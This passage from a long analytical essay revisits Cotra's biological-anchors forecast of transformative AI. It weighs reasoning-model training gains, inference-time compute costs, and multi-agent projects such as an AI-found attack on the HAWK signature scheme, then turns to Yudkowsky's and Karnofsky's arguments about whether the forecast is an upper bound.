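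That split is rough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off, so some of the apparent benefit of training comes from longer answers. With extended thinking on, it writes another 10 to 20 times as much. (The comparison also assumes that Anthropic made Claude 3.7 by adding reasoning training to Claude 3.5, which Ho and Berg consider plausible.)

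The total may also be too low. Later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more computation, but the curve attributes all their improvement to computation. This makes extra pre-training look more effective than it was, so matching o1 appears to take less of it than it really would.

The number of years of algorithmic progress that a gain represents is the halving time multiplied by log₂ of the gain:

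| Gain | Halving every 3 years | Halving every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2× (training alone) | 5 years | 1.1 years |
| 10× (training and longer thinking) | 10 years | 2.2 years |
| 100× (top of Epoch AI's range) | 20 years | 4.4 years |

If the compute needed for a given result halved every three years, all algorithmic progress between July 2020 and September 2024 would have cut it by a factor of about 2.6. Reasoning training would have exceeded that by itself, even without counting the gains from longer thinking. With an eight-month halving time, the gain from reasoning training seems equivalent to one or two years of strong progress.

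On a logarithmic scale, the full tenfold gain would also use up half of the short-horizon anchor's hundredfold ceiling. But only the 3.2× is a reduction in training computation. The rest depends on computation the developer uses each time the model answers a question, which Cotra's requirement doesn't include.

### Uneven gains

Using a halving time means assuming that the cost of the whole transformative model falls at one rate, but reasoning training has helped with some tasks far more than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that had suitable pairs of models. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points.

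The weak results include GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also found little improvement in personal writing with the o1 preview. Mathematics is easier to check than fiction, so developers can train on it more directly. But ease of checking doesn't fully explain the results, since reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers.

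The unevenness matters because a transformative model needs many abilities. Suppose half of its training computation goes into skills that become ten times cheaper and the other half into skills that don't change. The total falls to

0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55

of what it was, a saving of 1.8×. Putting 10× into the halving time would overstate the effect by a factor of more than five. On the other hand, if the skills that improve are the ones that had been keeping the requirement high, the saving could be close to the full factor of ten.

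Cotra chose slow halving times partly because of this kind of unevenness, and a forecaster can roughly correct for it by using a smaller gain. The unevenness alone doesn't put reasoning models outside her model.

### New abilities or existing ones

A harder problem is that some results of reinforcement learning may have no equivalent in pre-training. Epoch AI warns that a large gain can imply a pre-training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's. This matters less for Cotra, whose requirement assumes that developers have the data they need. The important question for her is whether a bigger base model could do the same things at all.

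Researchers test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If the base model eventually solves the problems that the reasoning model solves on its first attempt, reinforcement learning has only made success more frequent. More pre-training also does this, so a finite amount of it might produce the same result. If no base model would ever show an ability, however much pre-training it had, the compute-equivalent gain for that ability is undefined.

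In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. The finding that reinforcement learning can't make up for a weak starting model fits this view, but reinforcement learning could still add something to a good base model even if it depends on one.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports evidence for both sides from small models whose whole training history the researchers controlled. They pre-trained the models on synthetic problems with up to ten steps, then trained them on problems with 11 to 14 steps. Reinforcement learning let a model solve more problems within 128 attempts, but only when the training problems were slightly harder than those it could already solve.

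If that holds for large models, developers could keep extending a model's abilities by giving it steadily harder problems. After enough rounds, the model might do things that its base model would not do in any realistic number of attempts. The early reasoning models don't seem to have gone that far, since Epoch AI could match many of their scores to plausible amounts of pre-training. So there is little reason to put the gain outside Cotra's model for o1 and R1, but there may be more reason to for later models that have had much more of this training.

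### What prediction loss misses

Jared Kaplan's 2020 study was Cotra's main evidence on how data requirements grow with model size. In December 2026 Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that the quantity such studies rely on leaves out much of what makes current models capable.

That quantity is prediction loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Researchers often report the same information as perplexity, which in this case is 4.

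Pachocki had proposed that laboratories use loss to agree on limits to AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answers that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and Faisal gives the figures:

| Model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
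|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model OpenAI released in February 2025, predicts text better than the other three but scores well below o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The losses are equal partly because of how OpenAI built the models. SemiAnalysis says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and models with the same base have the same pre-training loss. (Epoch AI thinks o3 may have used GPT-4.1.) The comparison is still useful because it holds the base model roughly constant while the score rises by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that rise to reinforcement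 learning. Longer thinking also contributed.

Cotra's formula uses loss curves to estimate how many examples a large model needs, but two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Any halving time measured from loss has the same limitation, so it could be accurate and still include none of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

Base models have also started to improve faster. Cotra, who now works at METR, and colleagues analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning therefore can't explain all the progress in 2026.

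### One step or a faster trend

A single tenfold gain would lower the requirement once, and progress would then continue at its old rate. If reinforcement learning keeps producing new gains, the halving time should be shorter.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. It warns that its data from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, show a 40% acceleration from October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models, although it estimates that the first began five months before OpenAI released the o1 preview. Either that date is imprecise or something else was already speeding up progress.

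Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight kinds of curve predict later data. On three of four measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. This suggests both a jump in capabilities and a faster trend, although several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well.

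The three measures that show acceleration are the general index, METR's time horizons and a collection of mathematics tests, so they mostly cover mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, shows no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on that setting in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

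Later scores are also evidence against a single step. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026. Scores were therefore still rising by more than 14 points a year long after the first reasoning models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tries to separate this continuing progress from improvements in the base models. He analysed 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models predict text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the trend (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading private models, but it suggests that the benefits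 of post-training and longer thinking didn't stop with the first generation.

The trend may also look smoother for the industry than it was for individual developers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Many people attributed this to AI agents helping with AI development, but nostalgebraist suggests that the cause may just have been Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, each company sped up once, and nobody should expect the rate to keep doubling.

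A faster trend affects the halving time much more than a single step does. Suppose that, before 2024, training computation grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold, so effective computation grew 15-fold. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective computation, then for its rise to speed up from 8 to 15 points a year, effective computation must grow about 160-fold a year. With training computation still growing fivefold, algorithms would have to improve 32-fold a year, a halving time of 2.4 months.

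That is within MIRI's range and far from Cotra's two to three and a half years, but it isn't a good estimate of how quickly her requirement is falling, because the index mostly covers the kinds of task that reinforcement learning has helped most, and reasoning models' scores also depend on how much computation they use before answering.

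## Compute spent while a model is running

In her report, Cotra estimates how much computation it takes to run a transformative model, but she uses this estimate only to calculate how much it takes to train one.

### The cost of running a transformative model

Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second is for a model running at about human speed, or 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second. In a footnote, she adds that researchers can often choose the speed. For the long-horizon anchor, she expects they will need to run thousands of passes a second, because training would otherwise take too long.

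Open Philanthropy wanted an estimate of the brain's compute because the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it. Cotra's formula connects the two through F, the compute used for each subjective second of training.

On these figures, running the model takes little compute compared with training it. The short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP would run a transformative model for 10¹⁵ subjective seconds, or about 32 million years. A developer who took a year to train the model could then use the same hardware to run 32 million copies at human speed. An eight-hour working day would take 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $2,900 at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. It would cost about $3 once computation is a thousand times cheaper, which Cotra expected to take 25 years. Anyone who could pay for the training could easily cover the cost of running the model, so she had little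 reason to estimate running costs separately.

This reasoning depends on F being the same in training and in use, which isn't true of reasoning models. During pre-training, a reasoning model does one forward pass per token, like any other language model. In use, it may write thousands of tokens to do what takes a human a few seconds of thought. If a subjective second is the processing that replaces one second of human thought, F is much higher in use than it was for most of training.

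If a model with a hundredth of the parameters could make up for its size by running longer on each problem, training it would take about 4,000 times less computation. F during training would be 100 times smaller, and the model would need about 40 times (100^0.8) fewer examples. Cotra's model has no variable for this tradeoff between model size and running time, because H applies only to training examples.

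### Which computation counts as training

Some of the computation that developers spend on running models is still part of training:

| What the model is doing | Does the 2020 requirement include it? |
|---|---|
| Producing attempts during reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Working at length to create examples for a later model | Yes |
| Working at length on a user's task | No |
| Working on one task with many other copies and tools | No, and the unit is no longer a single model |

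In reinforcement learning, failed attempts count toward the total as well as successful ones, because training compares the two. Strictly, the programs that check the answers also count, because they are part of the training environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes Cotra as saying that running a video game took roughly as much computation as running the model that played it. She did not expect the environment's share to grow. Even at that ratio, including the environment would only about double the total, and checking a mathematical answer takes far less computation than running a game.

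Computation spent on long reasoning also becomes training computation when a developer uses that reasoning to teach another model, as in Cotra's scheme of composing short reasoning steps and then imitating the result. The developer runs the slow process once, and users get faster answers from then on. How to count this computation is less obvious when the model originally produced the reasoning for a customer. The new model still depends on that computation, so leaving it out would understate how much a developer starting from nothing would need.

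A model can absorb only a limited amount of working in this way. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so no amount of training lets it carry out an arbitrarily long calculation in one step. Some tasks also require a lot of output. A model writing a large program has to produce every line, even if it never makes a mistake.

Cotra's requirement doesn't count the compute a model uses while working on a user's task. If two models take the same compute to train and one needs ten times as much compute to do the same job, the requirement is the same for both. Running costs matter only to whether a model counts as "transformative". Cotra assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. A model that costs more to run than the workers it could replace would not be profitable in most jobs, so it might never speed up the economy enough to qualify.

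Teams of agents are harder to classify. In Carlini's experiment, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. They used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computation at Anthropic's prices, and the compiler could compile the Linux operating system's kernel. Cotra pictured many copies of one model working across the economy, and copying a model takes no further training, so it seems fair to count a model as transformative if teams of its copies can do what no single copy can.

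However, her definition leaves out the software that divides up the work, stores the results and keeps the agents from repeating each other's mistakes. A developer could improve that software and get a much more capable system without further training. If a team in 2020 could have written the software within a few years, a weaker model would have been enough, and the 2020 requirement was lower than an analysis of single models suggests.

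### Paying in training or in use

Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold compute-equivalent gain from reasoning makes it possible to compare the two ways of paying. Suppose an ordinary language model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP to answer a question. (These are round numbers for illustration.) A developer who wants better answers could do one of two things:

- Train a larger model with ten times as much computation. Under Chinchilla scaling, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training computation, so each answer would cost about 3.2 times as much.
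- Add reasoning training, which takes up to 20% more computation, and let the model write 30 times as much before it answers.

The factor of 30 is realistic, since Epoch AI's measurements imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking generated 20 to 60 times as much text as its predecessor.

The total for training and answering is then:

| Number of answers | Larger model (FLOP) | Reasoning model (FLOP) |
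|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 33 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |

For a small number of difficult questions, the reasoning model uses much less computation than the larger one. If a service answered a billion questions a day, the two models' total computation would be equal after about a month, and after a trillion answers the reasoning model would have used seven times as much as the larger one. In practice the gap would be smaller, because most questions don't need long reasoning and the developer could turn it off for those.

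Cotra's requirement would be the smaller amount of training compute, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in every row. A method that moves compute from training to running the model can therefore lower the requirement even if it raises total compute.

By the same estimates, having Claude 3.7 produce 10 to 20 times as much output was worth about a 3.2-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, matching a 1,000-fold increase would take about ten million times as much output. This extrapolates a long way from one model on a few benchmarks, and the returns may well diminish before that point.

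### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that most of the benefit of reasoning models comes from computation that someone has to pay for at every use. In October 2025, he reanalysed Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its likely base, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7's scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord drew a line through those scores and measured how far below it the older model fell. He attributes that gap to better training and the rest of the improvement to longer working:

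| Benchmark | Gain from training (percentage points) | Gain from longer working (percentage points) | Share from longer working |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares are higher than Epoch AI's even split, partly because Epoch AI attributes the benefit of Claude 3.7's longer ordinary answers to training, while Ord attributes it to the model working for longer.

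The percentages make the split between training and longer reasoning look more clear-cut than it is. As Ord says, the training also taught the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. If the older model had written 30 times as much, it might have gained very little, and most of the improvement would then seem to come from the training. The split therefore depends on whether the analyst adds the training or the longer reasoning first. In either case, the highest scores took up to 30 times as much computation per question, which is the part of Ord's argument that matters most for Cotra's forecast.

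Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the benefit of 100 times more run-time computation. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post that summarises Epoch AI's reply, says Epoch AI considered the evidence insufficient. The estimate relied mainly on OpenAI's charts for o1, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis.

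### Falling prices

The main reply to Ord is that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls quickly. gu-log reports that it falls by a factor of five to ten a year, which would cancel a 30-fold increase in cost in about one and a half to two years. Better hardware explains only part of this decline. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate offsetting the same increase would take eight and a half years.

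Newer models can also save compute by reaching an answer with less text, as gu-log illustrates with Claude Sonnet 4. Developers can encourage this by training a model on successful results that took longer reasoning to reach. The compute used to produce those examples then counts as training compute, which Cotra's requirement does include.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices for a given performance had fallen very quickly in mathematics, software engineering and other areas. But it also noted that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Ord's argument is about how developers reach a new level of performance, and the reply is about what happens to its price afterwards. Both can be right, because anyone who wants the best available performance may have to keep paying more even as last year's best gets cheaper.

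The two sides also disagree about whether AI is becoming more expensive compared with people. Ord argued that METR's data provide moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially. Redwood Research reached the opposite conclusion from METR's records of individual tasks. Its analysis persuaded Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, to retract in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* his January 2026 suggestion that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from run-time computation. By July he no longer expected the cost of this computation to be a significant constraint over the next few years.

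Redwood looked at tasks that models completed and that were about as long as each model could manage half the time. The models typically cost around 3% of what a person would charge, and this share did not rise from one generation to the next. Newer models wrote far more, mainly because they were doing much bigger tasks, which would also have taken a person longer. When Redwood counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months.

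Much of the disagreement comes from how Ord calculated hourly costs. He divided the budget at which a model stopped improving by the length of task the model could complete half the time. But that budget also covers successes on much longer tasks. By this method, GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task, yet its median cost for tasks that took people one to two hours was $1.29.

Redwood's method seems better suited to judging whether AI is affordable, but it has a selection problem. A model may succeed only on long tasks that happen to be cheap, while the more expensive ones count as failures and are left out of the calculation. Redwood found no upward trend when it included the cost of failed attempts, but it still couldn't tell how much succeeding on the failed tasks would have cost. The data also cover only one set of tasks, most of them in software.

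The 3% figure suggests that developers have some room to spend more. Wiblin notes that an AI could think for about 30 times as long on an important task before it cost as much as a person. He expects this to produce a single jump in performance, and not always a large one. Epoch AI's estimates imply that thinking 30 times as long would improve performance about as much as a fourfold increase in training computation.

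### HAWK and Fermat's Last Theorem

A 2026 result shows what developers can get from spending far more on a single problem. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years as a candidate for a US standard when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the company's usual prices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack.

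Several copies of the model worked together with access to software and published research. One copy rejected the central idea too early, another found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. An Anthropic researcher gave occasional advice, mainly about project management. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK.

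In the same project, Claude found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Finding it also cost about $100,000 and took a billion output tokens. Two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that the method was correct, so even a very capable system can leave people with a lot of slow work that measures of computation don't include.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was larger. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but checking his proof by computer meant writing out every step in a formal language called Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and using about six billion output tokens. Anthropic says in its technical account that people wrote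 no mathematics and no Lean apart from a one-line statement of the theorem.

Anthropic compares the model it used to Claude Fable 5.1, which is priced at $50 per million output tokens according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). At that price, the output would have cost $300,000. The full cost would be higher because the agents also had to read a lot of text.

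At about a fifth of a subjective second per token, six billion tokens amount to about 38 subjective years. Cotra estimated that a transformative model would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Claude probably used much less. Anthropic has not said how large the model is, but if it uses 10¹² FLOP per token, about three times as much as GPT-3, the output took 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is about 1/2,000 of Cotra's figure and less than a ten-thousandth of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if reading the input took ten times as much computation as producing the output, the whole project would use a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

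More computation alone was not enough. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others and lets agents find and reuse earlier results. This improvement did not require retraining the model, so it does not fit naturally into Cotra's halving time.

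Anthropic later repeated the proof with a newer model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the proof took 30 hours, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run by 1,000 agents. The new proof took about a ninth as long as the earlier one, but it used many more agents, so the shorter time doesn't show that it took less computation.

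### When running costs would change the forecast

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that test-time compute affected "a parameter Cotra wasn't measuring" and was probably too small to show up across so many orders of magnitude. This seems right for the early reasoning models. If longer thinking had the same effect as multiplying training computation by 3.2, it brought the forecast forward by about 1.4 years on Cotra's assumptions. That explains little of the error, since Alexander thinks her conclusion was about 20 years too late. The effect is also small compared with her uncertainty about how much training computation was required.

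That argument is weaker for projects as large as the Fermat proof. Six billion tokens is ten million times the length of a 600-token answer. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would be equivalent to 1,000 times as much training compute, or about eight years. The true figure could easily be much smaller, since a team of agents is not one long chain of reasoning and nobody has measured the trade-off at this scale. But a factor of 1,000 would matter a lot at the early end of the distribution. It would raise a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP to the equivalent of 10²⁹, between the medians for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

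If a model takes a lot of computation to run, the date of its successful training run could also be a misleading guide to when its effects will spread. Cotra pictures a transformative model that takes a great deal of computation to train but little to run. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, so its effects could spread quickly once it exists. In that case, leaving out run-time computation does little harm.

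A smaller model that does more computation on each task could be affordable to train several years earlier but too expensive to run for most jobs. Suppose running it cost 1,000 times as much as a human worker. If the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year, the model would cost the same as the worker in three to just over four years. If only hardware improved, at the rate Cotra assumed, it would take 25 years. Her method would give the date when a developer could afford to train the model, but most of the economic growth might come much later.

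Cotra thought a model could be transformative either by automating a wide range of jobs or by greatly accelerating research. Expensive computation is a much bigger obstacle to automating jobs than to accelerating research. A customer-service model, for example, has to do its work again on every call. A proof or a new drug design only has to be found once, so it may be worth paying for even if the model costs far more per hour than a scientist.

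## Whether the forecast holds if the methods change

Cotra's dates come from estimating the cost of one way to build transformative AI, training a very large model with 2020 methods. Developers may well build it some other way, but in Part 4 of her report she argues that her dates would still be useful if they did. Karnofsky quotes much of that passage in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

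### The same route or a cheaper one

The argument depends on three claims:

1. Training a transformative model with 2020 methods would work at some cost. Cotra's probability for this is about 90%.
2. Once a developer can afford that cost, somebody will probably build transformative AI, either this way or more cheaply.
3. Cotra's estimates of the cost, and of when it becomes affordable, are about right.

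If all three are true, her probabilities are too low, because they count only one of the possible routes to transformative AI. Her date is then a soft upper bound, meaning that transformative AI will probably arrive by then and may well arrive sooner.

Cotra applies this to two possibilities. One is that many technologies together transform the economy, without any single transformative model. The other is that researchers find an approach to AI so different that it no longer counts as a descendant of machine learning.

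In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky relies on this argument more than Cotra does. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the report and thinks developers are unlikely to use anything like its brute-force training. He guesses that narrow systems will prove useful first, attracting money and producing data on how people work with them. Their successors would gradually take over more of each job. Eventually some combination of systems would automate enough of science to be transformative, without depending on a single giant training run.

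He therefore contrasts the report with a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so he uses it only to judge which probabilities would be hard to defend. He gives a chance of transformative AI of at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

Those figures are lower than the model's own, which are 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Karnofsky says he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most topics would mean a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowers this to 50% because he thinks such an extraordinary prediction carries a burden of proof.

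### Why Cotra treated 2050 as a central estimate

Cotra calls her result "a rough central estimate" rather than an upper bound, because several things her model leaves out could delay transformative AI. She considers the estimate neither especially cautious nor especially aggressive. She admits that she is weighing many considerations in her head that a more rigorous analysis would handle separately. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) reports that the model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, both close to her overall view in 2020.

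Some of Ajeya Cotra's technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were too low. They gave more weight than she did to the anchors that need less computation, and they found the argument about less compute-intensive routes more convincing.

Cotra thinks the forecasting model probably overestimates the chance of transformative AI by a date like 2025, because a few years is too short to assemble datasets, test the AI system's reliability and satisfy regulators, even if the computation is affordable. She thinks it probably underestimates the chance by 2075, because researchers would have had decades to find an entirely different way to build it.

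A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let p be the model's probability for some year, d the chance that everything besides computation is ready by then, and r the chance that another route has succeeded if this one hasn't. The adjusted probability is

p × d + (1 − p × d) × r.

The values of d and r below are invented for illustration:

| By | Model's probability (p) | Everything else ready (d) | Another route (r) | Adjusted probability |
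|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 50% | 2% | 6% |
| 2050 | 47% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 2100 | 78% | 95% | 40% | 84% |

With these numbers, the two adjustments nearly cancel each other out in 2050, so Cotra's position is at least coherent. But someone who thinks data will be easy to get, or that new methods will come quickly, should expect transformative AI well before her median.

### Whether scaling would work at all

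Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, written mostly as a dialogue between himself and an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy. When the representative says the calculation must at least provide a soft upper bound, Yudkowsky replies that he doubts a larger GPT would get much beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something close to GPT might well succeed.

Yudkowsky's doubt is the most direct objection to the upper bound. If 2020 methods would never work, the date when they become affordable puts no limit on when transformative AI arrives. If the probability that they would work is 50% instead of 90%, and the anchors' weights shrink in proportion, the model's probability of transformative AI falls from 47% to 26% by 2050 and from 78% to 43% by 2100.

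Large language models kept improving past GPT-3's level and were still getting better in late 2026. This doesn't test Yudkowsky's exact claim, because developers also changed the data, architecture and training. It does support Karnofsky's looser version, that something not too far from GPT would keep getting better. But it doesn't show that scaling leads all the way to a transformative model. Cotra's medium-horizon median is about 100 billion times GPT-3's training computation, and no developer has come anywhere near that.

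Yudkowsky also applied the report's reasoning to past advances and found the results implausible. If better algorithms only halve the computation needed for a task every few years, he argued, then researchers using 2006 methods could have reached professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times the computation that DeepMind's AlphaGo used, and a pre-Transformer network could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation.

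Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap between LSTMs and Transformers that was much more than twofold and grew with scale, which supports him on this point. But this is mainly an argument against Cotra's halving times. Her 2020 requirement allows for vastly more than 16 times the computation of existing models, and an extremely inefficient method can still work eventually.

But some methods stop improving. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra computation helps a lot, followed by steeply diminishing returns, and that new algorithms succeed largely because their range is wider. Another commenter asked what a requirement in 2020 FLOP could mean if a transformative model lay beyond the useful range of 2020 algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired Cotra's report, answered that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough,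 and asked sceptics to name an obstacle. That is a fair challenge, but they may be unable to name one only because nobody has run the experiment.

### Data and other delays

Even if scaling would work, affordable computation might not lead to transformative AI soon, because developers might have no practical way to set up the training. Karnofsky gives this as one reason he puts the probability of transformative AI by 2036 below 50%, since 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and environments.

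On Cotra's assumptions for the short-horizon anchor, the ratio of affordable to required computation doubles about every ten months, so waiting five years for data would delay the forecast date as much as a requirement 64 times higher. That change is small within her range of 22 orders of magnitude, but it matters a great deal to someone asking about the next ten years.

One commenter on Karnofsky's reply worried about data, saying that language researchers had produced almost no new kinds of dataset in ten years and that reinforcement learning environments were still mostly video games. That changed when developers began training reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Developers still have much less to train on for tasks such as managing a company, where nobody can score an attempt quickly.

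Kokotajlo thought Cotra's framework could handle even a severe shortage of data. A forecaster who believes that data is the real limit could put more probability on very high computation requirements, then lower those requirements at the rate data collection improves. The calculation still works, but it no longer uses Cotra's 2020 training requirement, which assumes that developers already have the data. The amount added to the requirement would represent a delay that more computation might not remove.

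Another difficulty is that Cotra's forecast lets the largest training budget rise to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. A developer would hardly spend that much without good evidence that the run would succeed, so smaller models would first have to show convincing progress. If they didn't, developers might not buy the computation until years after they could afford it.

### Whether the numbers describe the method that succeeds

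Yudkowsky objected more broadly that the quantities in Cotra's formula might be irrelevant to the first successful design. He asked what would happen if an important part of the system were not a neural network.

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the report to a forecast based on electrical power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can supply 20 watts. An AI system may use the resource so differently from a brain that the comparison is useless.

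Karnofsky replied that a forecast based on power use would interest him if AI systems improved steadily as they used more power, seemed roughly insect-like when they used about as much as an insect, and were approaching the brain's power use just as they began to succeed at vision and speech. Power would also have to be the best measure available. He thinks computation meets these conditions and power doesn't.

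Yudkowsky said that the amount of computation evolution used is irrelevant because researchers use computation so differently from natural selection. But Karnofsky guessed that people can manage with no more computation than evolution used, because they can use it at least as intelligently. One commenter objected that evolution and researchers search in different ways and may not be heading for the same kind of solution, so the computation one needs reveals little about how much the other needs. Another answered that researchers know what evolution produced and have partly copied it.

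Karnofsky's argument for an upper bound requires only that researchers can find some way to build transformative AI with as much computation as evolution used, even if their methods differ from those the report assumed. A central estimate depends far more on the details of the method. If the first such system has no effective horizon length in any useful sense, it makes little difference whether Cotra's best guess for that length was a minute or a month.

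In the dialogue, the representative asks Yudkowsky to choose between two criticisms. If the report's route would work with about the estimated amount of compute, 2050 is a soft upper bound, and better methods should bring transformative AI sooner. If the route would need far more compute, 2050 isn't a good upper bound, but there is also no reason to call it too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that." He says the biological estimate reveals very little about when transformative AI will arrive, and that he believes for separate reasons that 2050 is too late.

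### Why a new method can't push the date back

Transformative AI arrives when the earliest successful route succeeds. If Tₛ is the date when scaled-up 2020 methods would succeed and Tₙ is the date for some new method, then

date of arrival = the earlier of Tₛ and Tₙ.

Suppose scaling existing methods would succeed in 2050 (Tₛ). A new method that succeeds in 2035 brings the date forward by 15 years, but one that would succeed only in 2070 doesn't change it, because somebody will already have used the existing methods.

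This asymmetry applies only to new methods. Errors in Tₛ can go in either direction, and a forecaster who underestimates the cost of scaling may expect transformative AI too soon. The asymmetry also depends on developers continuing to scale existing methods. If they all spent their money on a promising new method that failed, they would reach transformative AI through existing methods later than Cotra's calculation suggests.

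For example, if reinforcement learning on checkable problems makes a transformative model cheaper to train than Cotra estimated, her forecast date moves earlier. If it helps only with subjects like mathematics and programming, her date stays the same, because developers can still train larger models with more data.

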